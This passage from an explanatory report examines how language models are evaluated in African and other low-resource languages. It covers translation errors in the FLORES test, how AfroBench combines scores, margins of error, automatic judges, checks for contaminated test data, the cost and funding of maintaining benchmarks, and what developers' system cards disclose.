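| Xitsonga | No figures | 83 (8.2%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |

Many of the Hausa sentences were incoherent. The name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood was translated as *Iyayen Tsararru*, a word-for-word rendering of "planned" and "parents". Several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate, so the team suspects that somebody used machine translation. Exact matches were rare, but Google Translate may have changed since then. The Hausa text also often used plain b and d where the standard spelling has the hooked letters ɓ and ɗ.

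The isiZulu translation rendered Whitehall, the London street, as "white wall" and used three different names for January. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section implied that Nadia, the baby, was also the patient.

Volunteers made about 5 edits per corrected sentence in the Hausa development part and about 10 in the test part, which suggests they may have fixed only the worst test sentences. If so, the 6.9% figure is too low.

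We don't know how much the corrections change models' scores, because Abdulmumin and colleagues didn't rescore any translation system. They measured how much the volunteers changed by scoring the old translations against the corrected ones, as if a machine had produced the old ones. On the corrected sentences alone, the old translations got BLEU scores between 57 and 76.

If a system's score shifted by 20 points on every corrected sentence, its average over the whole test part would move by about 1.4 points in Hausa and 4.5 in isiZulu. That could reverse the order of two systems with similar scores. In Hausa, systems that resemble Google Translate would probably lose the most, because the old text shared some of its mistakes.

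The corrections need checking too. Some are clearly right, but others are partly matters of taste, such as replacing *pabamente*, which Northern Sotho borrowed from "pavement", with an older Sotho word. The team reports no agreement score, such as kappa, to show how often a second speaker would have made the same change. Its paper also seems to have swapped the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga versions of the example "I know them", a mistake that a reader of either language could catch.

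Abdulmumin and colleagues knew of no earlier published review of FLORES, but an appendix to *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) describes a small one. A Yoruba-speaking linguist checked a random 57% of the Yoruba text, leaving out numerals, and found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. By then, the test had been available to researchers for about a year.

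### Is there a shortage of people to check?

Marivate, who also worked on the FLORES corrections, thinks such problems have a common cause and calls it the "annotation scarcity paradox". Developers can produce models for more and more languages, but the pool of people who can evaluate them is not growing as fast. These people include annotators, linguists and community members with a say in how the work is done. Chatbots make the shortage worse, because judging whether a long answer is fluent, accurate and culturally appropriate takes more skill than labelling a tweet.

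Parts of this argument have good support. Benchmarks cover few of the languages spoken in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. The FLORES errors show that a famous test can go unchecked for years. Belay and colleagues found that few authors publish repeatedly on African NLP, which also fits the argument, though Marivate uses their survey mainly to support dividing the field's history into phases.

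The central claim, that the shortage is growing, has less support. Testing it would require figures from at least two different years on how many qualified evaluators a language has, how many hours they can work and how many hours benchmark makers want. Marivate gives no such figures. The review discusses selected papers instead of searching the literature systematically, and Marivate acknowledges that the evidence is mostly African. The underpaid "ghost workers" it describes filter toxic content and help train commercial models, and their situation may differ from that of benchmark annotators.

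The review's closing advice is openly based on Marivate's own experience. Marivate writes that some researchers avoid low-resource languages because they find the ethics too difficult, and recommends building one small, carefully checked dataset rather than scraping millions of words. Marivate offers these points as reflections for others to test. They seem sensible, but citing them as findings would misrepresent them.

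FLORES also suggests a different explanation, that for large languages the shortage may be mostly one of money and coordination. Hausa has about 77 million speakers, and volunteers, some of them students, were able to correct the text, but apparently nobody had organised or paid them to check the whole translation. Marivate's explanation is more convincing for a language with a few thousand speakers and no trained linguists.

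Marivate also describes ways to use evaluators' time better. One is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A team could then have its speakers focus on the most informative questions. But the method needs a fair number of checked questions to make these estimates, and the languages with the fewest evaluators are the least likely to have that many.

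### How AfroBench turns 22 datasets into one score

After checking the labels, a collective still has to decide how to combine the results. *AfroBench* is the best-known attempt to do this for African languages, with 22 datasets, 15 tasks and 64 languages. Its overall score comes from three steps:

1. A model does each task in every language that has data for it, and a scoring rule gives a result from 0 to 100.
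2. The team averages the results to get one figure per task. Translation gets two figures, one for each direction, which makes 16.
3. The overall score is the plain mean of the 16 figures.

GPT-4o's score of 59.6 is the average of 16 figures, which add up to 953.8. These figures use different metrics, so the average isn't a percentage, although people have quoted it as 59% across 64 African languages. Some of the figures are the share of correct answers, while named entity recognition uses an F1 score and translation uses ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters match a human translation. Summarization uses BERTScore, which relies on a language model to estimate how similar a summary is to a reference.

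Points on different scales aren't equivalent. On summaries, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 66.2 and GPT-4o scored 66.5. In maths, they scored 5.1 and 49.8. Summary scores therefore add almost as much to a weak model's total as to a strong one's.

The score also covers the 64 languages unevenly. Translation and topic classification cover more than 50 languages, but question answering across languages covers nine. About 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets, so a model could be unable to do maths in most of them without lowering its score.

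A single odd result can also decide which model comes first. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by 59.6 to 58.5, but its lead shrinks to 0.1 points without reading comprehension, where it scored 69.2 to Gemini's 52.7. On the English version of one of the reading tests, Gemini scored 69.6, while Gemma 1.1 7B, a much smaller Google model, scored 87.9. Something other than poor reading, such as answers in an unexpected format, probably lowered Gemini's score.

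Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. For most tasks, the team tried five wordings and reported the best result, so that a model wouldn't be penalised for doing badly with one of them. GPT-4o's best results were 5.3 points above its average across wordings, and 25 points above it in maths. Someone who writes one ordinary prompt in Yoruba can therefore expect worse results than the table shows. The appendix also gives the averages.

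AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version, is more useful for comparisons with English. It has seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. GPT-4o averaged 66.0 in the African languages and 85.1 in English, a gap of 19 points (reported as over 25 in the paper's introduction). Gemma 2 27B, an open model, had a gap of 37. Swahili had the best results among the African languages and Wolof the worst. A large web collection contains about 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili text and 5 megabytes of Wolof.

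On the full benchmark, small models that the team trained for particular tasks averaged 70.4 on tasks with training data, compared with 58.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general model on those tasks. A clinic that only needs to sort messages in Hausa might have been better off with one of these small models than with GPT-4o.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect set of questions is only a sample of those a team could have asked. If a model gets 60% of 250 questions right, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 250, or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 6 points either way, so the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 54% and 66%.

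AfriMGSM, the maths test that AfroBench takes from IrokoBench, is this size. Halving the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions and four times as much work for translators and checkers. Adding more languages doesn't help much, because they all use translations of the same 250 problems, and if those problems happen to suit one model, they may suit it in every language.

*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) tested how results vary with the number of sentence pairs. In Kinyarwanda, the model AfroXLMR-large averaged 36.0% on samples of 50 pairs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. On samples of 500, it averaged 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A team with only 50 pairs might have thought that the model had some ability in Kinyarwanda, when its score was no better than random guessing among three answers.

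The margin of 0.3 looks too small, since the formula above predicts about 2 points for 500 items. The samples of 500 probably overlapped heavily, in which case a completely new set of 500 pairs could give a noticeably different result. Margins of this kind also don't account for wrong labels, bad translations or a prompt that happened to work well.

### What newer models score

AfroBench has not kept up with new models. An October 2025 copy of its project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the lead. By then the team had added a few models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to the smaller version, AfroBench-Lite. A year later, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 in its discussion of AfroBench-Lite.

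Other tests suggest that newer models do better. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests how well models can work out the grammar of sentences in nine African languages. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o linked 46% of words to the right word in the sentence, GPT-5.2 linked 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro linked 70%.

In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked claims about culture and news against evidence. It was right 97.5% of the time in English and 81.9% on average in ten African languages. Swahili had the lowest score, 71.2%, compared with 79.2% for Wolof, although models usually do much better in Swahili than in Wolof. The low score may be due more to the Swahili test items than to the model's ability in the language.

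The highest scores come from a developer. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score:

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

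If Fable 5.2 got 90% of the questions right in English, it would get about 89% right in Yoruba. In an older table from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1's Yoruba score was 80.3% of its English score, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5's was 52.7%. The older figures come from a different translation of MMLU, so the comparison is not exact, but the translation probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

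The best models answer multiple-choice questions in Yoruba nearly as well as in English. The gap is still larger for small models, which many apps use because they are cheap. Apart from Arabic, the only African languages in the table are Swahili and Yoruba, and both have far more text than Wolof or Ewe. Picking an answer from four options also doesn't test whether a model can write good Yoruba.

### Automatic scores and automatic judges

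The easiest way to rate a model's writing is to compare it with a human-written reference, as BLEU and ChrF do. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that researchers developed many such measures largely for English. These measures work less well in languages where words take many different endings or where people spell the same word in several ways, because a good answer can look very different from the reference.

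A result in *AfriScience-MT* (2026) may be an example. Translating scientific texts from Yoruba into English, GPT-4o scored 50.9 and Gemini 3.1 scored 55.7. From English into Yoruba, both scored exactly 20.0, although Gemini did better than GPT-4o in all five other languages. The newer model seems unlikely to have improved everywhere except in writing Yoruba. If the reference translations and the models use tone marks differently, the scoring would count correct words as mismatches, and improvements in the model's Yoruba would barely raise its score.

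Researchers can also train a model to predict how people would rate a translation. COMET works this way, but it covers too few languages for AfroBench, so its team used ChrF as a compromise. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, used a version of COMET for African languages, which they say agrees much better with human ratings. They also tested more languages than AfroBench-Lite normally does, so their averages aren't comparable with the original ones.

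For chatbot answers, many developers now use a large language model as the judge. They give it the question, the answer and some criteria, and it returns a rating. This costs far less than paying speakers, but the judge learned from the same uneven supply of text as the models it rates. A judge with poor Wolof may miss a grammatical error, and if it has learned the same falsehood about Senegal as the model, it will mark a wrong answer as right. Earlier studies that Uppadhyay and colleagues cite found that such judges often disagree with people, especially in low-resource languages and on questions about culture.

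In one such case from AfroBench, a Yoruba tweet called Igbo people brainless. Annotators labelled it as hate because it targets an ethnic group, but Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it as merely abusive, even though the instructions explained the difference. The model gave the right label only after seeing five examples. Native speakers also often confuse the two categories, so a judge can't be expected to get them right from a definition alone.

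A collective can test a judge by having it and two speakers rate the same 200 answers as acceptable or not, then calculating kappa for each pair of raters. If the speakers' kappa with each other is 0.7 and the judge's kappa with each of them is 0.3, the judge is a poor substitute for a speaker. If all three values are about 0.7, the collective can probably let the judge rate the rest, with occasional checks. The collective should repeat this test for every language, since a judge that is reliable in Swahili may not be in Luo.

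### Has the model seen the questions?

A model can also score well because its training data included the test, or the English original of a translated test. This is called contamination. When a language has only one test, contamination can ruin the only evidence of how well models handle that language.

Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for contamination with two methods. The first, STAMP, compares a model's performance on the original questions and on paraphrases of them. One AfriMGSM problem says that Ryan plants 2 flowers a day in his garden and asks how many he has after 15 days if 5 didn't grow. A model that can solve this should do just as well if the problem says that Ryan adds two flowers to his garden every day. If it does consistently better on the original wordings, it has probably seen them before.

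The team had a large model, Qwen-3.5 397B, write nine paraphrases of every item. The team then tested each combination of model and language and flagged those where a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The second method, the Data Contamination Quiz, tests whether the model can pick out the original question from near-copies. GPT-4.1 makes four near-copies by swapping words for synonyms. The model first chooses from only the near-copies and a "none of these" option, which shows whether it favours certain positions, such as the first. The team then puts the original in positions the model tends to avoid. With five options, a model guessing at random should pick the original about 20% of the time.

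| Test | STAMP: combinations flagged | Quiz: originals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (maths) | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions) | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE (regional exam questions) | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| FLORES (translation) | 1.2% | Not tested |

The 21.0% for AfriMGSM is the share of model-language combinations that STAMP flagged (26 of 124), not the share of questions that leaked. Chance alone would produce about six flags, so some models very likely had seen the problems in some form. The evidence of contamination is even stronger for MGSM. But across all nine datasets, STAMP flagged 4.6% of combinations, about what chance would produce, so the low figures for Global-MMLU and INCLUDE aren't evidence of contamination.

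They are also weak evidence that these tests are clean. Earlier studies using other methods found contamination from FLORES in all seven models they tested, whereas STAMP found almost none. The seven models that Uppadhyay and colleagues tested are also fairly small open ones, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether Claude or Gemini has memorised Global-MMLU.

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that low readings in low-resource languages may reflect weak test methods rather than less exposure to the questions. Both methods depend on a language model to rewrite the questions, which it may do badly in Wolof. In Amharic, GPT-4.1's near-copies of AfriMGSM questions differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% for Global-MMLU in English. Even a model that had memorised a question could hardly pick out the original from such similar copies.

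The AfriMGSM results fit this explanation. On average, models recognised 45.7% of the originals in English but 15.3% in the other languages, which is below chance. The models may have seen only the English problems, but the quiz would give much the same result if it didn't work in the African languages.

Even the name of a test affects the quiz results. The team gave models the same 100 English maths problems twice, labelled once as MGSM and once as AfriMGSM. The share of problems the models recognised changed by 9.7 points on average, and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. Differences of that size between two models or two languages therefore don't prove much.

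A collective with enough writers could avoid paraphrases by preparing two sets of questions of the same kind and publishing only one. If a model scores 80% on the public set and 60% on the private one, it has probably seen the public questions. With 250 questions in each set, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. The private set wouldn't stay private forever, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

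## Paying for the work and keeping a benchmark in use

A team with a private set of questions has to replace them eventually. It also has to correct mistakes, keep the files online and test new models as they come out. Much of this work comes after the team has published its paper and spent its grant.

CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language access, supported several African evaluation projects from September 2024 to March 2026. It concluded that benchmarks are "living systems, not static PDFs" and that their makers should budget for maintenance and for training local contributors.

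### What upkeep involves

Hosting is usually the cheapest part of a benchmark. A thousand text questions take up less space than a photograph, and Hugging Face stores public datasets for free. Even 500 hours of uncompressed speech needs only about 58 gigabytes. The main risk is that nobody maintains the files, as with the Congolese radio corpus, where nearly all the web links no longer work.

Corrections are harder to manage because they change old scores. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the team then finds that 40 of the stored answers are wrong. The model had given the correct answer to 30 of those questions and the wrong stored answer to five, so its score rises to 725. Comparing this with another model's score on the uncorrected test would be misleading. CLEAR Global therefore recommends version numbers and a log of changes. A team that has saved every model's answers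 can rescore them all with a script. If it kept only the percentages, it has to pay to run the tests again, and by then companies may have withdrawn the older models.

New questions cause a similar problem, since they may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. The team can keep some old questions in every version to check for this. The team also needs to test new models, or the results become outdated, as AfroBench's have.

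### A budget for one language

Suppose a collective wants 1,000 multiple-choice questions written by Wolof speakers themselves. It pays everyone $17 an hour, the rate that Chomphooyod and colleagues paid the annotators of SEA-NLI. They don't report how many hours the annotators worked, so the following figures are assumptions: a speaker can write five questions an hour or check 20, two other people check each question, and one question in ten needs rewriting.

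After publication, the collective tests 12 new models a year with five wordings of each question. Two speakers also rate 200 longer answers from each model. Each request uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the requests cost $137.50 per model.

| When | Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Write 1,000 questions | 200 | $3,400 |
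| Once | Check each question twice | 100 | $1,700 |
| Once | Rewrite 100 questions | 20 | $340 |
| Once | Train six people | 30 | $510 |
| Once | Coordinate the work for six months | 260 | $4,420 |
| Once | Total | 610 | $10,370 |
| Every year | Correct reported errors | 48 | $816 |
| Every year | Write and check 200 new questions | 60 | $1,020 |
| Every year | Run 12 models and inspect the results | 72 | $1,224 |
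| Every year | Rate the longer answers | 240 | $4,080 |
| Every year | Coordinate, two hours a week | 104 | $1,768 |
| Every year | Pay for model use | None | $1,650 |
| Every year | Hosting and small fees | None | $100 |
| Every year | Total | 524 | $10,658 |

On these assumptions, a year of upkeep costs slightly more than making the test. Over five years the collective would spend $63,660, and a funder who pays only for a dataset would cover the 16% that goes on the original questions.

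Ratings by speakers are the largest yearly expense, so a collective might want to use a model as the judge instead. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) compared fluency ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash and native speakers on a scale of 1 to 5. The model's ratings differed from the speakers' by an average of 0.12 points in Indonesian and 1.70 points in Hitu, a small language spoken in Indonesia. Its Hitu ratings were usually too high. A collective could therefore save money by using the model for Indonesian, whose speakers are easy to find, but not for Hitu.

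The budget leaves out taxes, equipment and university overheads. It may also underestimate how much checking is needed. For the Vietnamese part of SEA-NLI, annotators reviewed 120 pilot items and 300 unfiltered ones before they reached the final 221. The Filipino part had only one reviewer in the last round, so the team could not calculate agreement between reviewers. But $17 an hour is more than most annotators earn. At the $10 an hour that Masakhane paid for labelling names, the test would cost $6,100 to make and $6,990 a year to maintain. A collective with several languages could also share a coordinator and the testing software among them.

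### Volunteers, donations and short grants

If volunteers did all the yearly work, the bill would fall to $1,750, but they would together have to spend about ten hours a week on work that rarely leads to a new paper. Someone who enjoyed writing questions about Senegalese food may not want to rate 200 answers from the twelfth model of the year.

Small donations are unlikely to fill the gap. Masakhane accepts them from $5 a month on the fundraising site Open Collective, where it lists three contributors. Maintaining the Wolof test would take 178 people giving that amount. Masakhane has used the site for limited goals, such as sending people to a 2023 workshop in Rwanda, and small donations suit those better.

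Most benchmarks depend on project grants. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records $249,400 over 18 months for an African speech recognition benchmark and guidelines. That is large compared with the Wolof budget, though speech costs more to collect than text and the project covers several languages. But the benchmark will still need maintenance after the grant ends.

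CLEAR Global's project, which the Gates Foundation also funded, supported two benchmarks at the University of British Columbia, Sahara for text and SimbaBench for speech. Both have public leaderboards that somebody has to keep updating now that the project is over. A university team may well find more funding, but grant reviewers tend to prefer new research to maintenance.

IrokoBench drew on five short-term sources of money, so its organisers had to meet five sets of conditions and deadlines. AfroBench relied on credits from two providers, which are free, time-limited use of computing or models granted by the company that sells them. Credits suit a team that needs to test an expensive model once. In the Wolof budget, credits for every model would save $1,650 a year, but the collective would still have to pay speakers $8,908. Credits also make the team dependent on companies whose products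 it is testing.

Chenai Chair directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the Masakhane volunteer network. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, asks how a project can continue after its funding ends. The Hub has been working with the Lacuna Fund, which paid for many earlier datasets, to find those datasets and keep them accessible.

According to Techawk's *Lacuna Fund Projects Supporting NLP Technologies Across Africa Set to Receive Funding* (2021), the Lacuna Fund's backers were Google.org, the Rockefeller Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and a German government initiative. Google.org and IDRC now also fund the Hub. A collective with many past grants may therefore depend on fewer donors than it seems to.

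### Masakhane becomes an institution

Masakhane's chair describes its early work as done "by the bootstraps", when people laughed at the idea of AI in African languages. By February 2025, donors were asking the group for advice. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reported a pledge from the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada. Masakhane was in talks to become their hub for African language research.

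The Hub belongs to the Masakhane Research Foundation, a legal organisation in Kilifi, Kenya. Two of its grants are public:

- Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave $3 million for work on more than 40 languages, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*.
- The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records $4,998,785 over 40 months from September 2025.

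*The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (Chair, 2026) also lists Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry as funding partners but gives no amounts. The Gates grant may be part of the $10 million pledge, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

The Masakhane African Languages Hub lists four staff members on its website: a Chair, a project manager, and two people who handle grants and finances. Having half the staff in those last two roles would be unusual for a volunteer group, but a foundation that gives $5 million expects careful accounts. Unlike BigScience, the Hub can also sign contracts and pay people. Its plan covers five years, longer than any of the project grants above.

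The plan is ambitious for its funding. The Hub wants 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, and Chair also describes benchmarks in up to 100. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that another project, African Next Voices, recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation. At that rate, about $244 an hour, the Hub's 25,000 hours would cost $6.1 million, over three quarters of the two public grants combined. The real figure could be higher if African Next Voices had other funding, or lower if the Hub can reuse existing recordings.

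The Hub would then have to divide what is left between benchmarks and other work. Maintaining 100 tests like the Wolof one would cost about $1.07 million a year, while the Gates grant provides $1.5 million a year for everything. The Hub could spend much less on each language, for example by testing fewer models or rating fewer answers. But neither grant description mentions benchmarks. Google refers to datasets, translation models and voice technology, and the Gates Foundation to "language models and tools".

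The funders also have their own priorities. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that the foundation wanted vocabulary for specific uses such as HIV, reproductive health and small-scale farming. It had good reason, since a South African HIV chatbot had run on models that didn't recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease. But a collective that wanted to test poetry or political argument would probably have to look elsewhere for funding.

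Brey estimated that about 40 African languages would need $50 million over four years, five times the sum pledged. Even a large programme can lose donors quickly. USAID, the American aid agency, belonged to the same donor group until the US government dismantled the agency in early 2025.

### Who runs LINGUA Africa

LINGUA Africa is the largest recent competition for this kind of money, and its partners describe its leadership differently. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says in its *Announcement Successful Applicants* that it leads the programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* presents the four as joint founders. When Microsoft announced the winners, it thanked the other three for their support with evaluation and selection, which suggests that Microsoft ran much of the process. It seems safest to call LINGUA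 Africa a joint programme. All winners receive computing credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and some also receive cash. Neither announcement breaks down who provides the cash.

The programme chose 26 projects, about 3% of more than 800 applications, and announced them in August 2026 at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. Applications came from 64 countries, and 85% were from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). If each proposal took 20 hours to write, the unsuccessful ones took more than 15,000 hours in total, enough to maintain the Wolof test for 29 years.

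The suggested funding limits are higher for applications than for tests. Benchmarks fall under "model or tool development", with up to $100,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits. A project that puts a tool into use, such as an advice service for farmers, could ask for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits. Most winners probably received far less, since TechBuild.Africa's *Microsoft, Partners Announce $1 Million+ 'LINGUA Africa Open Call' Program* puts the whole programme at just over $1 million, which would be about $40,000 per project.

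None of the 26 project titles mentions a benchmark or evaluation, while ten refer to health or medicine. Some projects may still produce tests, since people who build a speech corpus normally set part of it aside for testing. Twenty-one of the host organisations are in Africa, including the Kenyan office of the World Health Organization. HausaNLP, a Nigerian research community, will work on four Hausa dialects, and a college in Arusha will build an open resource for Tanzanian Sign Language. These are valuable projects that an overseas company would be unlikely to start, but this kind of competition does little to help people keep an existing test up to date.

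### BigScience ended and SEACrowd trains successors

BigScience avoided the question of lasting income by planning to end. Its model and much of its data remain on Hugging Face.

Other projects reused BigScience's methods and materials. In September 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, a similar open collaboration to build models for programming. Cohere For AI used an expanded version of xP3, a BigScience collection of training data, to train its Aya-101 model.

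This is a good record for a workshop that lasted about a year. It worked because a finished model or training set can be useful without maintenance, even if it slowly becomes outdated. A benchmark without a maintainer declines faster, because its questions leak and its results stop covering the models people use. A collective that plans to disband could first give its tests to a university or library, with some money to maintain them.

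SEACrowd has continued as a community and now runs an apprenticeship programme, through which Sinanta and colleagues carried out their study of six Southeast Asian languages. Three of the seven authors describe themselves as independent researchers, so the programme evidently reaches some people without a university post.

Their study also had a small budget. The team generated 9,000 texts per language but could pay for human ratings of only 810. It left two open models out of the full evaluation, partly to spend its annotation money on stronger ones.

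An apprenticeship teaches newcomers how to run an evaluation, so they can replace volunteers who leave. It helps less with maintaining benchmarks, because an apprentice who needs a first publication will prefer a new study to rerunning an old test. SEACrowd could give each apprentice one existing benchmark to update as practice, though someone experienced would have to check the results.

### Proposals for lasting income

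An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can spend the returns. If the organisation can safely spend 4% a year, maintaining the Wolof test forever, at $10,658 a year, would require about $266,000. Maintaining 100 such tests would require $26.6 million, more than double the $10 million pledge. A donor may not want to lock up so much money while people still lack basic tools in their languages. A fund for a few languages seems more realistic, and the collective could also spend the whole fund over ten years.

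A collective could charge companies instead, although no company is yet known to have paid under the NOODL licence. Selling test questions is also a problem, because any copy that reaches a developer could end up in training data. The collective could keep the questions to itself and charge for running the test. With ten customers, each would have to pay about $1,070 a year for the Wolof test. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would need a reason to buy.

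Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays speakers of Indian languages around $5 an hour, well above local wages, to record and transcribe speech. If it later sells the same data to another client, the speakers receive a share of the proceeds.

This is fairer than a single payment, and it suits large training datasets that several companies want. It would raise less money from a small test that the collective wants everybody to use for free. If the speakers agree, a collective could sell training recordings and use part of the income for its benchmark.

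African start-ups that sell services in African languages are also trying a cooperative, the Huniki Federation. The Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records $1 million in core support for the federation from August 2025 to July 2028. Core support is especially useful to a new organisation because it can pay for salaries and rent instead of one specified product. Huniki will have to show by 2028 that revenue from customers can replace the grant.

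Governments can pay for tests, as they do for dictionaries and official statistics. Singapore's National Research Foundation supported SEA-NLI, which covers Singapore and seven other countries, through a national programme for language models. Singapore has the most items in the test, with 424, while Cambodia has 65. The difference may be due more to how many suitable items the team could produce than to who paid.

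Public money can still follow the priorities of the state that provides it, and it can stop after an election. A government might also be reluctant to fund tests in a language whose speakers want independence. But for an established national language, public money is probably the most natural source of a small yearly budget.

### Independence and unpaid work

An obvious objection to paying for evaluation with company and foundation money is that funders may have a stake in the results. Microsoft and Google sell AI models, and both support LINGUA Africa. They can influence the results without changing a score, by helping to decide which projects get money. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that trains people to work with data, warned in Cheney's article that big technology companies could become the main users of African datasets. Chair advises people to "follow the money" and thinks companies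 became interested in these languages once they saw a market.

Yet Chair runs an organisation that takes money from those companies, and there is a good reason to take it. The Wolof test needs 524 hours of work a year. A researcher at a European university might do some of this during paid working hours, but a schoolteacher in Dakar with a second job could not. If nobody is paid, mostly people with comfortable incomes will write and judge the questions. They may know Wolof very well, but they could easily overlook what a market trader or a farmer would ask.

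Chair points out that people who have digitised their own languages already miss international meetings because they can't afford the flight or get a visa in time. Refusing outside money would shut more of them out. A collective can take the money and still limit the funder's influence, for example by letting speakers choose the questions and publishing results before the funder has seen them. It would have to negotiate those terms before it hires anyone, because a grant is much harder to turn down once it pays the staff.

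## Getting frontier developers to use the tests

A collective could win all of those terms and still have no large company run its test. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, decide for themselves what to measure before a release. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks that can run to 200 pages. If a card has no Wolof score, a customer in Dakar has to rely on whatever outsiders have measured.

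### What system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives results in five African languages, which is unusual. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a single exam in 13 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists three multilingual tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists two. For the Claude models, the last column gives the number of languages in the full public test, but Anthropic may have tested fewer.

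| Model | Published | Multilingual tests | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | ARC-Easy and TruthfulQA in translation | 5 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Uhura Eval | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | MMLU in translation | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Global MMLU | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | INCLUDE | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | MILU | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Global MMLU | 42 |
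| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | MILU | 11 |

Researchers at university and company labs made MILU, which tests knowledge in languages used in India. None of the three tests in the Claude cards came from Masakhane, SEACrowd or BigScience.

The tests also take up little room. Multilingual results fill at most two of the Opus 5 card's more than 190 pages. Anthropic says there that "output quality varies by language" but doesn't break down the training data by language. INCLUDE was in the July card but not in the September one, less than six weeks later.

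OpenAI's recent priorities are similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a list of the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They concern cyberattacks, attempts to trick the model, alignment, monitoring and risky situations, and none is about how the model behaves in different languages.

### A review of 23 model releases

Five cards from two companies are a small sample. Uppadhyay and colleagues went through the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eight were closed. Each release got a point for every "yes" to these questions:

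1. Does the developer disclose which languages make up the training data?
2. Does it report results on any multilingual dataset?
3. Does it list the languages it tested?
4. Does it name a method for detecting contamination?
5. Does it report what that method found?

The average score was 1.87 out of 5, with 2.47 for open-weight models and 0.75 for closed ones. Eight releases, or 35%, came with no multilingual results. Eleven of the 15 open-weight developers listed the languages they had tested, but only one of the eight closed ones did. No closed developer disclosed the languages in its training data.

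INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM were the most popular multilingual tests, and each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. AfroBench and IrokoBench almost never appeared. Of all the possible pairings of the 23 models with the datasets, 93% had no reported result. Someone choosing between two models for a Bengali help line would therefore rarely find the same test in both reports.

Developers close to a language's speakers did not always report evaluations well. Sarvam, an Indian company, trained its model on 22 Indian languages but seems to have evaluated it mainly on a new test it made itself, with a language model as judge. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, acknowledged that it was "very English centric".

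The GPT-4o card shows how the scoring works. It describes the training data as web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video but gives no breakdown by language, so it gets no point for the first question. It earns 2 points for reporting multilingual tests and naming the languages. It mentions no contamination check on those tests, so the total is 2 out of 5.

A company that translated one exam into French and disclosed it would also get 2 points. The score measures openness, and a developer can be open about very weak testing. The score is still useful because outsiders can't judge the quality of tests they don't know about.

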